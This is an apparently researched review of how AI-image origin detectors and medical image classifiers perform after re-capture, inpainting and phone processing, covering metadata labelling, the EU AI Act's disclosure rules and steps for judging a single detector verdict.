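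For *CheXphoto*, Phillips and colleagues photographed X-rays displayed on computer monitors to create a public collection for training and testing classifiers. A phone on a tripod took 10,507 of the training photographs automatically, and a doctor took another 1,000 by hand. Between batches, the researchers changed the room, lighting, phone position or screen finish. They also made digital copies with simulated glare, moiré and tilt, so that others could study each effect separately. A doctor checked that the simulated changes left the images good enough for diagnosis.

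Rajpurkar, Joshi and colleagues (2021), in *CheXternal*, used the collection's 668 test photographs to compare eight classifiers from different teams. A doctor had taken these photographs by hand, with five seconds for each. The main measure was the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect reports and about 0 for guesses. It combines true and false positives (TP and FP) with true and false negatives (TN and FN):

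MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The average MCC over five conditions fell from 0.570 to 0.534 (95% interval for the fall 0.024 to 0.048). All eight classifiers did worse, but the size of the fall varied by condition. The average fell from 0.643 to 0.580 for an enlarged heart and from 0.621 to 0.571 for fluid around the lungs. It did not clearly change for fluid in the lungs.

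AUROC fell by no more than 0.013 for any of the five conditions, so the classifiers still ranked the X-rays almost as well. *CheXpedition* (2020), an earlier test, found a similarly small fall in average AUROC, from 0.924 to 0.916. As with surgical ink, what a classifier reports at a fixed threshold can change more than a small change in ranking would suggest.

Rajpurkar and colleagues also compared the classifiers with three radiologists. On average, five of the eight classifiers did not differ significantly from the radiologists, and three did worse. But the radiologists read the original images, so the comparison does not show how well people would have read the photographs.

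Photographs of film raise a separate question because film has no grid of screen pixels. In *Comparing the Output of an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm in Detecting Radiological Signs* (2024), Ridhi, Robert and colleagues tested qXR, a program that looks for signs of tuberculosis. Some of the researchers work for its maker, Qure.ai. They compared the program's output on 1,278 digital X-rays with its output on phone photographs of the same X-rays on film. They used a fixed threshold of 0.5 and treated the majority opinion of radiologists as the correct answer.

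qXR flagged 628 of the 681 positive X-rays from the digital files and 618 from the photographs. Among the 597 negative ones, it flagged 107 and 124. The total number of flagged X-rays therefore rose only from 735 to 742, and neither change in agreement with the radiologists was statistically significant.

These totals hide many flips. Ridhi and colleagues give an agreement of 0.81 between qXR's two sets of reports, measured by Cohen's kappa, which allows for matches expected by chance. With these totals, chance alone would make about 51.2% of the reports match. The share that actually matched is therefore:

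0.512 + 0.81 × (1 − 0.512) ≈ 0.907

About 9% of the reports, or roughly 120, changed in one direction or the other. The average score moved by 0.09, although the median was 0.72 for both versions. The two radiologists who read both versions of every X-ray were not perfectly consistent either, with kappas of 0.53 and 0.85.

A more recent test found a clearer rise in false alarms. In *Bridging the analog divide*, Codlin, Dao and colleagues (2026) used Genki, another tuberculosis program, on X-rays from 1,466 adults in Ho Chi Minh City. They printed the images on film and photographed the film on a light box in a dark room, with the phone on a tripod. The AUROC was 0.94 for the digital files and 0.92 for the photographs, a difference that could be due to chance.

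They then set a separate threshold for each version so that Genki caught 91.4% of the 58 people with tuberculosis. The false-positive rate was 10.7% with the digital files and 18.9% with the photographs, a difference of about 115 false alarms among the 1,408 people without tuberculosis. The photographs needed a higher threshold, 0.230 instead of 0.200, because they raised the scores of many healthy people. A clinic that used photographs but kept the threshold for digital files would have at least as many false alarms, and probably more.

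Both film studies used careful instructions and controlled lighting. A hurried photograph of film held against a window could produce more errors, so these results do not cover every way a clinic might use a phone.

### Origin detectors after re-capture

A phone photograph of a generated picture is a real photograph of generated content, so the correct answer for an origin detector depends on how origin is defined. *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) labels each image by its original source, so re-capture never changes the correct answer.

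Their collection, RRDataset, contains 10,000 genuine and 10,000 generated images. The genuine ones include everyday scenes and news photographs of wars, disasters and political events. The researchers made two altered versions of the collection. For the first, they sent every image two to six times through services such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Instagram. For the second, they either scanned a print of each image or photographed it as a print, on a screen or as a projection, using each of the four methods for about a quarter of the images.

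Li and colleagues tested 17 detectors, nearly all of which they had also trained on part of RRDataset, and 10 multimodal models without extra training. The table shows some of the results before and after re-capture.

| Detector or model | Fakes caught, original | Fakes caught, re-captured | Genuine flagged, original | Genuine flagged, re-captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRCT | 93.5% | 64.3% | 4.5% | 3.8% |
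| DIRE | 89.7% | 1.4% | 1.8% | 1.1% |
| SAFE | 98.3% | 2.3% | 11.8% | 1.2% |
| AIDE | 79.0% | 76.0% | 21.1% | 16.9% |
| GramNet | 81.3% | 79.5% | 25.4% | 38.0% |
| Fusing | 87.2% | 30.8% | 7.5% | 26.0% |
| GPT-4o | 96.3% | 69.2% | 7.3% | 23.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 85.1% | 62.3% | 5.4% | 14.6% |

DIRE and SAFE classified almost every re-captured image as genuine, whatever its source. Two effects could explain this. Blur and resampling weaken the generation trace, and the camera adds its own noise and colour pattern, which a detector may have learned to associate with genuine photographs. The test does not separate these effects.

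Two other detectors, Fusing and GPT-4o, missed more fakes and flagged more than three times as many genuine images as before. GramNet's recall hardly changed, but its false-positive rate rose by more than 12 percentage points.

DRCT and AIDE did about equally well on re-captured images, with balanced accuracies of 80.3% and 79.6%, but DRCT missed more fakes and AIDE flagged more genuine photographs as fake. Li and colleagues suggest that AIDE was stable because it uses CLIP's broad features, but they did not test AIDE without those features.

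Sharing and re-capture can also have very different effects on the same detector. DIRE caught 90.3% of the fakes after they were shared on social platforms, but 1.4% after re-capture. Fusing caught 7.4% after sharing and 30.8% after re-capture. The published results combine prints, screens and projections, so they do not show which a detector handles worst.

### Simpler detectors on the same images

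Zhou, He and colleagues (2026), in *Simplicity Prevails*, also used RRDataset but tested a simpler design. They trained only a final layer on top of large pretrained networks, as UnivFD does with CLIP. For training, they used images from a single generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4, and matching genuine photographs. One version used MetaCLIP 2, which matches pictures with captions, and another used DINOv3.

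| Detector | Fakes caught, original | Fakes caught, re-captured | Fakes caught, shared | Genuine flagged, original | Genuine flagged, re-captured | Genuine flagged, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPR | 74.9% | 8.3% | 0.2% | 4.3% | 4.5% | 0.2% |
| SAFE | 79.2% | 6.6% | 0.9% | 12.6% | 7.2% | 0.3% |
| DDA | 89.5% | 29.8% | 53.2% | 5.8% | 3.9% | 6.7% |
| MetaCLIP 2, final layer | 93.9% | 71.9% | 71.3% | 21.6% | 20.9% | 7.0% |
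| DINOv3, final layer | 93.0% | 64.7% | 71.2% | 4.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% |

NPR and SAFE caught fewer than 1% of the fakes after sharing. After re-capture, they caught 8.3% and 6.6% respectively, although the paper's text gives the figure as under 1% for both conditions.

The "accuracy" of about 72% for MetaCLIP 2 is its recall, the share of fakes it caught. It also flagged about a fifth of the genuine images as fake, with or without re-capture. The DINOv3 version caught fewer re-captured fakes but had far fewer false positives, so its balanced accuracy was higher, at 80.6% compared with 75.5%. DDA's 29.8% is also recall, and its false-positive rate fell slightly.

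NPR caught 38.7% of the re-captured fakes in the test by Li and colleagues, who had trained it on part of the collection, but only 8.3% in the test by Zhou and colleagues, who had not. A published result on RRDataset therefore needs a note on whether the detector had already been trained on similar images.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that recent pretrained networks do well because their training data included many generated pictures from the web. As evidence, they compared two versions of DINOv3 on Chameleon. The version trained on web images detected 89.5% of the fakes, while one trained only on satellite images detected 12.1%. But satellite images also lack the people, rooms and objects in ordinary photographs, so the comparison does not prove that exposure to generated pictures caused the gap.

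### What people and better prompts can do

Re-capture also makes generated images harder for people to recognise as fake. Li and colleagues showed 120 images to each of 192 participants. One group saw everyday scenes, and the other saw subjects such as war and disaster. The everyday group recognised 64.9% of the original fakes but 42.0% of the re-captured ones. The other group recognised 46.2% of the originals and 29.2% of the re-captured images.

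After seeing a few labelled examples, the everyday group recognised 63.2% of the re-captured fakes and the other group recognised 38.4%. No group repeated the test without seeing examples, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

The researchers then gave multimodal models examples and instructions that described the effects of sharing and re-capture. GPT-4o's average accuracy on re-captured images rose from 73.1% to 78.6%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 73.9% to 77.8%. Newer models have replaced both, so an operator would have to measure the benefit again.

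### Recognising re-capture itself

A classifier can also learn to detect that an image is a photograph of a print or screen, whatever the picture shows and whoever made it. This is useful in identity checks, where a photograph of a passport on a screen suggests that the person may not have the passport. Face recognition has a similar problem when someone holds up a picture of an authorised user.

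*Mitigating S-RAHA* describes a classifier meant to run on a phone and stop people from forwarding re-captured pictures. Its test set contained 225 original photographs and 225 photographs of screens. The classifier wrongly flagged about 4 originals (1.78%) and missed about 2 re-captures (0.89%). With so few images, the true rates could be as high as about 4.5% and 3.2%.

The false alarms were mostly photographs with strong motion blur, pictures taken through glass or near reflective surfaces, and heavily compressed files. These share some defects with re-captured images. The misses occurred when moiré was faint. The test covered several types of screen but no prints, so the error rates do not apply to photographs of paper documents.

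A positive result shows that an origin detector may be unreliable for that image. After re-capture, DIRE flagged 1.4% of the fakes and 1.1% of the genuine images, so a result of "genuine" gave almost no information about the source. A positive result does not show that the picture is generated, because people also photograph genuine pictures on screens.

### Watermarks and metadata

A watermark can survive re-capture if it is designed to. StegaStamp, the scheme mentioned earlier, trained its encoder and decoder with simulated blur, noise, colour changes and tilt between them. The hidden message therefore has to remain readable in many views, the same principle that makes some adversarial perturbations durable. The tests on RRDataset did not include watermark readers, so they do not show how these would compare with passive detectors on the same re-captured images.

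Photographing a print or a screen loses the original file's metadata, because the camera creates a new file with its own metadata. A camera that signs its photographs could also validly sign a photograph of a screen. The signature would correctly show which camera took the photograph, but not where the picture on the screen came from.

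## When a photograph is flagged for how it was processed

A person who runs a photograph through an origin detector usually wants to know whether the scene is real. The detector works from patterns in the pixels, so its report is closer to a test of whether the file has been through a generator's software. These two questions have matching answers for an untouched camera file and for a picture generated from a text prompt, but not when AI software processes a genuine photograph without changing the scene, or when someone replaces a small part of the scene and keeps every other pixel.

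Suppose a homeowner uses an AI tool to remove a garden hose from a photograph of a house. Many such tools work by inpainting, in which a generative model fills a marked area, called the mask, with new content. If the tool uses a latent diffusion model, it encodes the whole photograph with an autoencoder, generates new lawn inside the mask, and decodes the whole picture. This slightly alters the house and the sky too. If a detector flags the result, the cause could be the new lawn or the changes everywhere else.

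### Separating the edit from the processing

*AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* separated these two causes with 30,000 sets of three matching images. Each set contains a genuine photograph, an inpainted copy, and a version called Inpainting Exchange, which keeps the synthetic content inside the mask and restores the original pixels everywhere else. The photographs show faces, streets, rooms and various everyday subjects. Most edits are small, with a median mask covering about 4% of the picture.

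A detector that responded to synthetic content would flag both edited versions about equally often. The researchers tested 14 research detectors and two commercial services, Hive Moderation and Sightengine. The table shows the flagging rates for some of them. The rates for genuine photographs are calculated from the published accuracy and recall.

| Detector | Genuine photographs | Inpainted | Inpainted, original background restored |
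|---|---|---|---|
| Hive Moderation | 1% | 83% | 10% |
| Sightengine | 1% | 86% | 12% |
| Corvi2023 | 1% | 89% | 11% |
| DDA | 3% | 98% | 20% |
| B-Free | 3% | 98% | 65% |
| C2P-CLIP | 27% | 66% | 38% |
| UnivFD | 5% | 16% | 15% |

The accuracy of the commercial services fell from 91.4% to 54.8% and from 92.6% to 55.5%, although the synthetic region was the same. Accuracy was close to 55% because the services still passed almost every genuine photograph but missed about nine in ten of the edited ones, not because they were guessing. Usage limits meant that each service processed only 1,000 images, but that is more than enough to establish a fall of this size.

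UnivFD hardly changed because it had already missed most of the ordinary inpainted images. Across all 16 systems, the ones that did best on ordinary inpainting lost the most accuracy. Some of that pattern is unavoidable, since a detector that starts near chance has little accuracy to lose.

Restored backgrounds also occur in practice, because some common editing tools keep the original pixels outside the edited area. Corvi2023 had an accuracy of 58.1% on images from one of these tools, Photoshop's Generative Fill. Two people who remove the same hose with different software can therefore get different reports from the same detector.

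### Testing one cause at a time

An inpainted image differs from the original photograph in its new content and its processed background. Restoring the original background introduces a third factor, the seam where original and generated pixels meet. The researchers made versions of the photographs that combined these factors differently and measured how often Corvi2023, a detector that relies on fine patterns, flagged each version.

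| Version | Synthetic content | Background through autoencoder | Seam | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine photograph | No | No | No | 1% |
| Genuine photograph, autoencoder only | No | Yes | No | 91% |
| Inpainted, then original content put back in the mask | No | Yes | Yes | 88% |
| Inpainted | Yes | Yes | No | 89% |
| Inpainted, original background restored | Yes | No | Yes | 11% |
| Inpainted by RePaint, which has no autoencoder | Yes | No | No | 10% |

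The autoencoder alone raised the flagging rate from 1% to 91%, even though the pictures contained no synthetic objects. Replacing all the synthetic content in an inpainted image with the original content lowered the rate only from 89% to 88%, while restoring the background instead lowered it by 78 points. The seam does not explain that drop, because Corvi2023 flagged about as few of RePaint's pictures, which have no seam, and softening the seam did not restore detection.

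However, the one-point difference understates the effect of the content. Corvi2023 already flags about nine in ten images whose background has been through the autoencoder, so new content has little room to raise the rate further. With an original background, adding synthetic content raised the rate from 1% to 10% or 11%, an effect of roughly 10 points, compared with 90 for the processing.

The study treats "real" as the correct report for all six versions. This is reasonable for the first three, which contain only what the camera captured. The other three contain synthetic content, so flagging them is correct if the user wants to know about any generated content.

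Other detectors also flagged genuine photographs after the round trip, but their rates are hard to interpret without the rates for untouched photographs. Those baseline rates are again calculated from the published results.

| Detector | Genuine photographs flagged, untouched | Genuine photographs flagged, autoencoder only |
|---|---|---|
| Corvi2023 | 1% | 91% |
| DDA | 3% | 94% |
| C2P-CLIP | 27% | 68% |
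| SPAI | 42% | 61% |

SPAI flagged 61% of the photographs after the round trip, but it had already flagged 42% of the untouched photographs. The increase of about 19 points is far smaller than for Corvi2023 or DDA, so SPAI's result is weaker evidence for the same explanation.

The researchers also gave detectors only part of each picture. Corvi2023 was right 94.9% of the time when given only the background of an inpainted or genuine image, slightly more often than with the whole picture. With only the edited area, it was right about 75% of the time, whether or not the background had been restored. A CLIP-based detector did much better with the edited area alone (87.5%) than with the full inpainted picture (65.8%). So the synthetic content contains usable evidence, but the rest of the picture can dilute it, as Deshmukh and colleagues suggested.

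### Why the round trip is detectable

The study's explanation starts from the fine grain in a photograph. It treats each image x as a scene s plus random sensor noise n:

x = s + n

The autoencoder's code is much smaller than the image, so it can store little of the noise that differs from pixel to pixel. Suppose two photographs have the same code, but noise makes one pixel 97 in the first and 103 in the second. If the decoder outputs 103, the squared error is 36 for the first photograph and 0 for the second, an average of 18. If it outputs 100, the squared error is 9 for both. Training that penalises squared error therefore pushes the decoder towards 100, which removes the grain from its output.

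The same reasoning in general form uses the law of total variance, where z is the code:

variance of x = variance of the average x for each z + average variance of x within each z

In the example, the pixel varies around 100 with a variance of 9. The decoder's output does not vary, so the last term, the variance that the round trip discards, is the full 9. Sensor noise is strongest in the finest patterns, or high frequencies, so the loss is concentrated there. A detector can measure this loss anywhere in the picture, including unedited areas.

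This argument assumes that training mostly minimises squared error and that the code is almost independent of the noise. The first assumption holds only partly, because developers also train modern autoencoders to produce convincing texture. The researchers describe the second as supported by measurements but not guaranteed. The argument also covers only lost detail, while the inpainted images also contain a faint grid-like pattern at high frequencies, and detectors may respond to either the lost detail or the added pattern.

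The measurements are stronger evidence than the derivation. The researchers compared the frequencies in the backgrounds of inpainted images with those in the originals, and the autoencoder round trip accounted for 97.3% of the difference. The denoising steps that generate the new content added only 1.6%. A simple classifier that used only the background's frequencies separated genuine photographs from inpainted ones with an AUROC of 0.941. In ordinary inpainting, 43% of the total pixel change was outside the area the user had asked to edit.

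A further proof concerns the best possible detector. If D is the divergence between genuine and edited images, a measure of how much their statistics differ, then with equal numbers of each:

highest possible accuracy ≤ 1/2 + √(D / 8)

The study shows that restoring the background lowers D if the background contributes more to the difference than the edited area does. This condition held for masks covering up to about 80% of the picture, which includes 99% of the collection. But the formula gives only an upper limit, which is 75% when D is 0.5. When D is 2 or more, the limit is at least 100% and so excludes no result. The proof therefore does not show that every detector must fail on the exchanged images, and one detector tested did much better than the rest.

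### B-Free, a partial exception

*A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* introduced the detector B-Free. Its developers trained it on genuine photographs paired with reconstructions of the same scenes, and designed it with inpainting in mind. When the original background was restored, its accuracy fell from 97.4% to 81.1%, which was still the highest of any detector on those images. The table shows how often it flagged edited images, by mask size.

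| Mask, as a share of the picture | Inpainted | Original background restored |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5% | 95% | 51% |
| 10–20% | 98% | 65% |
| 20–40% | 99.5% | 90% |
| Over 40% | 100% | 99% |

B-Free does better than chance on the smallest masks, although *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* describes its 51% detection rate there as chance level. Random guessing would also flag half of the genuine photographs, whereas B-Free flagged only about 3% of them. At these rates its balanced accuracy is about (51 + 97) / 2 = 74%. B-Free misses about half of the smallest edits, but its flags are still evidence that a picture was edited.

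But B-Free also depends on the background. At the smallest mask size, restoring the background lowered its recall by 44 points, even though the edited area stayed identical. With ordinary inpainting, it was more likely to flag pictures whose original backgrounds had a lot of fine detail, which is unrelated to the edit. With the background restored, the size of the edit mattered most.

Retraining helped only partly. Training B-Free on images with restored backgrounds raised its accuracy on such images from 81.1% to 84.7%, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary inpainted images from 97.4% to 84.2%. Training on an equal mix of the two avoided most of that loss, with accuracies of 83.6% and 96.8% respectively. No version exceeded 61.2% on restored-background images from an inpainting model absent from the training set.

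### What people notice

People also respond partly to the processing. In the same study, 153 participants judged 20 images each as real or AI-edited. They wrongly called 28.4% of the genuine photographs edited, and correctly identified 63.8% of the inpainted images and 56.2% of those with restored backgrounds. They called edited images "edited" about twice as often as genuine ones, whereas people who couldn't tell the difference would have done so equally often for both, so the 56.2% reflects more than the near-guessing the researchers describe. The participants kept more of their ability to detect edits than the commercial services did.

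How far the detection rate fell depended on what was outside the mask. When the edit did not touch the main subject, restoring the background lowered the rate by 15.5 points for portraits but only 0.6 points for rooms without people. The autoencoder had slightly altered the faces, and participants seem to have noticed. Passing a photograph through an autoencoder without editing it can therefore make a face look a little different from the person, so flags on such pictures may not all be mistakes.

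### Photographs from phones

Most photographs now come from phones, which often merge several exposures and clean up the result with neural networks. Keuper and Keuper (2025), in *Deepfakes*, argue that such cameras compute photographs instead of taking them, so the line between genuine and generated pictures needs a new definition. They also point out that most collections used to test detectors contain genuine images that are ten to fifteen years old, from before such processing became common.

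Six detectors were tested on a few dozen photographs from two recent iPhones. Only one, DCT, did worse in poor light, when a phone merges and cleans up more, so the test is limited evidence that processing causes false alarms. DCT flagged none of the pictures taken with an iPhone 13 mini in good light, half of those taken in poor light, and every picture from an iPhone 15 Pro. LGrad, another of the six, flagged 78% of the pictures in good light and 60% in poor light.

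The pictures were also RAW files, so they lacked the JPEG compression of the photographs that detectors are usually trained on. The experiments with GenImage showed that some detectors report "AI-generated" merely because JPEG compression is absent. The test was too small, and its pictures differed from normal photographs in too many ways, to show how often phone processing causes a photograph to be flagged.

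In *LAION-Mobile*, von Stryk and Keuper (2026) later ran a much larger test, using 12 detectors on 9,115 phone photographs from the web, though one slow detector, DIRE, processed only 738. They identified phone photographs by their metadata and filtered out screenshots, drawings and other non-photographs. They set each detector's threshold so that the share of fakes it missed equalled the share of real images it wrongly flagged, first on older images from a generator called ProGAN and then on a modern collection. The table shows some of the results.

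| Detector | AUROC, modern collection | Phone photographs flagged, older threshold | Phone photographs flagged, modern threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnivFD | 0.60 | 0.2% | 39.1% |
| AEROBLADE | 0.59 | 94.6% | 51.5% |
| CNNDetection | 0.47 | 10.5% | 17.4% |
| Effort | 0.46 | 3.6% | 91.3% |
| AIDE | 0.42 | 44.6% | 83.1% |

With the modern thresholds, the 12 detectors flagged between 17% and 91% of the genuine phone photographs. The way these thresholds are set produces many false alarms, whatever camera took the images. If a detector has an AUROC of 0.60, as UnivFD does, and its scores roughly follow bell curves, its two error rates are equal at about 43%. UnivFD's threshold would therefore flag about 43% of the genuine images in the modern collection, and its 39.1% for phones is no worse. Effort's 91.3% is much higher than this reasoning predicts, so something about the phone photographs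 did affect it.

The low rates in the middle column are not reassuring either. UnivFD flagged almost no phone photographs at its older threshold, but it also missed nearly all modern fakes.

Von Stryk and Keuper compared phones with heavy neural processing and phones with none to find out whether the processing caused the false alarms. Only two of the 12 detectors flagged more photographs from the heavily processed group. Four flagged fewer, including Tiny-LaDeDa, whose rate was 49 points lower, and the other six showed no clear difference. Newer phones remove more noise, and the researchers suggest that some detectors mistake noise for a generation trace. Light made little difference for ten of the detectors, although AIDE's flagging rate was 25 points higher in very low light.

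The "heavy" group contained only phones from 2018 to 2020. Of the roughly 676,000 photographs in the full collection with a known phone release year, just 212 came from phones released in 2021 or later. This test therefore can't be used to estimate a false-positive rate for current phones, and the few dozen iPhone pictures are too few to estimate one.

### When the camera invents detail

Some phone processing can alter what a photograph shows. *Addressing Image Authenticity When Cameras Use Generative AI* (Masud, Punnappurath and colleagues, 2026) describes generative software for digital zoom and low light, which fills in detail that the lens or sensor could not capture. Most of the invented detail is harmless texture, but in the paper's examples, zoom software turned an "R" on a licence plate into an "A" and an "M" into an "N", and changed the gaze and mouth in a face. Low-light software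 made a QR code unreadable.

An origin detector that reports "camera photograph" for the licence plate would be right about the device but would not help verify the number. Flagging the picture as "generated" would be correct if the word covers any image containing invented detail, but not if it means only images made from a text prompt. The researchers, some of whom work for Samsung, did not test origin detectors, so their examples do not provide a false-positive rate.

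One proposal is for the camera to save what is needed to recover the image as it was before generative processing. When the phone takes the picture, it has both the earlier and enhanced versions, so it can train a very small network to calculate the earlier one from the enhanced one. It stores this 180-kilobyte network in the file's metadata. In tests with public enhancement software, the recovered photographs typically differed from the earlier versions by about 6 grey levels. A user could then compare the licence plate in the two versions. An earlier proposal stored only a map of the pixels that might be invented, which would warn the user about the plate but not show what the camera had originally recorded.

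### Denoising, upscaling and object removal

Photo editors offer similar processing after the picture is taken. There is little evidence on how often this processing causes false alarms, and the evidence differs for each tool.

None of these studies measured a false-positive rate for AI denoising, and the indirect evidence is mixed. Denoising removes the fine grain that an autoencoder also removes, which could make a photograph look generated, and AEROBLADE flagged nearly half of Pandey's blurred photographs. But the phone study suggests that removing noise makes some other detectors less likely to flag a picture. A tester would have to measure the effect separately for each detector and each denoising program.

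AI upscaling enlarges a picture and adds plausible detail. *Adversarial Magnification to Deceive Deepfake Detection through Super Resolution* (2024) found that, after upscaling, detectors of manipulated faces missed more fakes and flagged more genuine faces. These detectors look for altered faces in video frames, so the result may not apply to detectors of fully generated pictures. Pandey's test of enlargement does not show whether it applies, because it used ordinary resizing, which adds no new detail.

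The Inpainting Exchange study did not report object removals separately, so the closest measurements are its rates for inpainted images. Every edited picture contained some synthetic pixels, so these are not simply false-positive rates. The closest result to a pure false alarm is that Corvi2023 flagged 88% of inpainted pictures whose original content had been put back.

### Labels based on metadata

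A platform can also base a label on metadata, where editing software may record that someone used a generative tool. A small edit then gets the same label as a large one, unless the metadata records the size of the edit and the platform shows it.

In May 2024, Meta began putting a "Made with AI" label on images on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, partly on the basis of their metadata. Photographers complained that it appeared on real photographs they had only retouched. In July, Meta changed the wording to "AI info", acknowledging that minor edits could trigger the label and that it did not always match what people expected. The new wording was less misleading, but in September Meta moved the label into a menu for images that AI had only edited, so people had to open the menu to learn of the edit. The label stayed in view on images that AI had generated.

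Metadata labels and pixel-based detectors can therefore fail on different photographs. A small edit that preserves the original pixels may escape most detectors but still produce a label, because the editing software recorded it. If a photograph is encoded and decoded by an autoencoder, a detector may flag it even though it has no label, because the software kept no record. Agreement between the two methods is some evidence about the file's history, but neither shows whether an edit changed the picture's meaning.

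Young and colleagues describe how someone could exploit this to discredit a real photograph:

1. A person opens a genuine camera photograph in a generative editing tool.
2. They make a small, unimportant change with a "fill" or "erase" function.
3. The tool adds a signed record, and possibly a watermark, stating correctly that AI modified part of the image.
4. A platform reads the watermark and displays only "AI-generated" or "AI-modified".
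5. Viewers conclude that the event in the photograph never happened.

They call this a reversal attack because it makes authentic content appear synthetic. Nobody has forged anything and the record is accurate, but the platform creates a false impression by leaving information out. They propose showing a small version of the original photograph and marking the region that changed, so that viewers can judge whether the edit matters. The Decoder's *Microsoft's research argues AI media authentication doesn't work reliably* reports that Microsoft has made no binding commitment to follow the report's recommendations on its own platforms.

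Someone can also use an origin detector, instead of a label, to discredit a real photograph. They give the photograph to a generative model, get a similar synthetic picture, and publish the detector's correct verdict on the copy as if it applied to the original. Young and colleagues argue that only a digital signature on the original file dependably protects against such claims. They present both cases as examples of what is possible and do not estimate how often either occurs.

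False labels also appear without an attacker. Tampa Bay 28, a Florida television station, reported that Instagram had labelled a photograph of a rock wren "likely made with AI". The photographer, Alex Marine, said he had spent two days near Utah's Great Salt Lake getting the shot. He first thought he had edited the picture, but when he checked the file with the reporter, he found he had only cropped it.

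The cause is unknown. The program he used for cropping could have written misleading metadata, a pixel-based detector could have made a mistake, or Instagram could have relied on something else. The word "likely" suggests an estimate but does not identify the method. Meta did not respond to the station's questions, and the only account of the editing is the photographer's. The case shows that a cropped photograph can receive such a label, but it is not evidence that cropping causes it.

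Marine also said that Instagram had wrongly questioned his identification of birds in two other photographs, for example by calling a king rail a Virginia rail. Those would be errors about what the pictures show, not how they were processed, so he seems to have encountered errors from both kinds of classifier.

### Should every generative edit be disclosed?

One response to these cases is to stop labelling minor edits. The opposing view is that people should disclose any use of a generative tool, however small. The size of an edit is a poor guide to its importance, as a changed digit on a licence plate shows, and the editor may have a reason to call an edit minor. A rule that covers every generative edit is also easier to apply consistently than one that depends on the editor's judgement.

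Young and colleagues give this view some support. They note that a minor modification can change an image's meaning while leaving it similar enough to match the original in a database search. But they also expect most media to contain some AI-based alteration soon, and point out that photo apps may apply touch-ups without users realising that AI is involved. If nearly every phone photograph carried the same label, the label would no longer distinguish an invented event from a brightened sky. They recommend showing where the edits are, which still discloses them and lets viewers judge how much they matter. This works only if the editing software records the edited region correctly and the platform keeps the record.

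Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers of generative systems to mark their output in a machine-readable way as artificially generated or manipulated. It exempts systems that perform "an assistive function for standard editing" or do not substantially alter the input or its meaning. Removing noise or correcting brightness would normally fit this exception. Removing a person from a photograph of a meeting probably would not, because it changes who appears to have been there. Removing a garden hose is harder to classify. It changes the scene, but whether the change is substantial depends on whether the picture is a holiday souvenir or evidence in a dispute about an accident.

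A separate duty in Article 50 applies to people and organisations that use AI to make deepfakes. The Act defines these as generated or manipulated content that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. The definition sets no minimum size for the manipulated area, so a small edit to a news photograph could count as a deepfake.

The code of practice that accompanies Article 50 is voluntary and cannot change the exception in the Act itself. Its first draft, published in December 2025, distinguished fully AI-generated content from AI-assisted content, which is closer to the distinction Meta adopted after the complaints. According to The Decoder, the maximum penalty for breaking the marking rules is 15 million euros or 3% of global revenue, whichever is higher. A cautious provider may therefore prefer to mark every output, including those the exception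 covers. If a platform then labelled every marked image "AI-generated", it would repeat the problem of 2024 with photographs that the law did not require anyone to mark.

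## How to judge a single verdict

Error rates measure how often a detector is wrong across a collection of images, so they don't show whether a particular flag is a mistake. An editor, moderator or photographer with a single flagged image has to combine the verdict with what people know about the file and the scene. This takes seven steps.

1. Find out what the tool looks for: a watermark, metadata or statistical traces in the pixels.
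2. Get the earliest copy of the image that anyone still has.
3. List the processing between the camera and the copy that the tool checked.
4. Compare the image with its original, or with frames taken just before and after it.
5. Check where in the picture the tool locates the signal, if it shows this.
6. Look for evidence outside the pixels, such as witnesses or other photographs of the event.
7. Write down what remains unknown.

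These steps are for origin detectors. A doctor who doubts a content classifier's report of "melanoma" can examine the mole again, but looking at a picture rarely settles how it was made.

### What the tool looks for

Several technology companies now offer public detectors, but most look only for marks that certain companies' products add. The table draws on a comparison by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2026). The first row also uses an October 2026 report by Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, because Google's newest tool covers more companies.

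| Tool | What it looks for | Whose output it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Google's SynthID Detector | SynthID watermark | Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao |
| OpenAI's detector | SynthID watermark and C2PA metadata | OpenAI |
| Meta's detector | Content Seal watermark | Meta |
| TikTok's detector | Watermarks and C2PA metadata | TikTok, CapCut and other ByteDance tools |
| Nvidia's Synthetic Video Detector | Statistical traces in video | Many generators |

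A negative result from any of the first four tools is no evidence about whether another company's generator made the picture. The tools can also miss pictures they should catch. The EBU found that SynthID's detector missed a Google-generated image when it was photographed on a screen, and cites a Reuters test in which Meta's tool missed some of Meta's own images after they were cropped. Google's help page *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* says that if an image has no SynthID watermark, Google's AI did not create or edit it. That is too strong, because altering the picture may have removed the watermark.

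The software around a detector can fail too. Schenk (2026) reported in *Warning* that Google's Gemini chatbot repeated its first SynthID result for every later file in the same chat. A genuine photograph uploaded after a generated picture therefore appeared to have a watermark. Google fixed the fault in July 2026, but people may still have verdicts from earlier chats in their notes. Starting a new session for each image guards against similar faults.

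A chatbot's answer may come from the model's assessment of the picture instead of a watermark check. The two methods produce different errors, so the user needs to find out which one the chatbot used.

### Results on images in circulation

*WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on pictures that people had shared. The benchmark contains 600 AI-generated or edited images, many of which had circulated as evidence for false claims, and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. Reviewers accepted an AI image only if they had evidence about that particular picture, such as its creator's admission or the photograph it was made from.

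The researchers tested 10 visual detectors, which output only a score, and 14 multimodal models. Six of the multimodal models were trained specifically to detect fakes, and the other eight were general-purpose.

| Group | Mean recall | Mean false-positive rate | Mean balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual detectors | 27.6% | 11.6% | 58.0% |
| Specialised multimodal models | 38.7% | 17.8% | 60.4% |
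| General multimodal models | 51.9% | 5.6% | 73.1% |

All ten visual detectors had lower balanced accuracy on this collection than their averages on eight others. One detector, which the researchers had trained themselves, fell from 95.0% to 60.6%. For 222 of the 600 AI images, at least 18 of the 24 systems labeled the image "real", so agreement among several tools does not establish that a picture is genuine.

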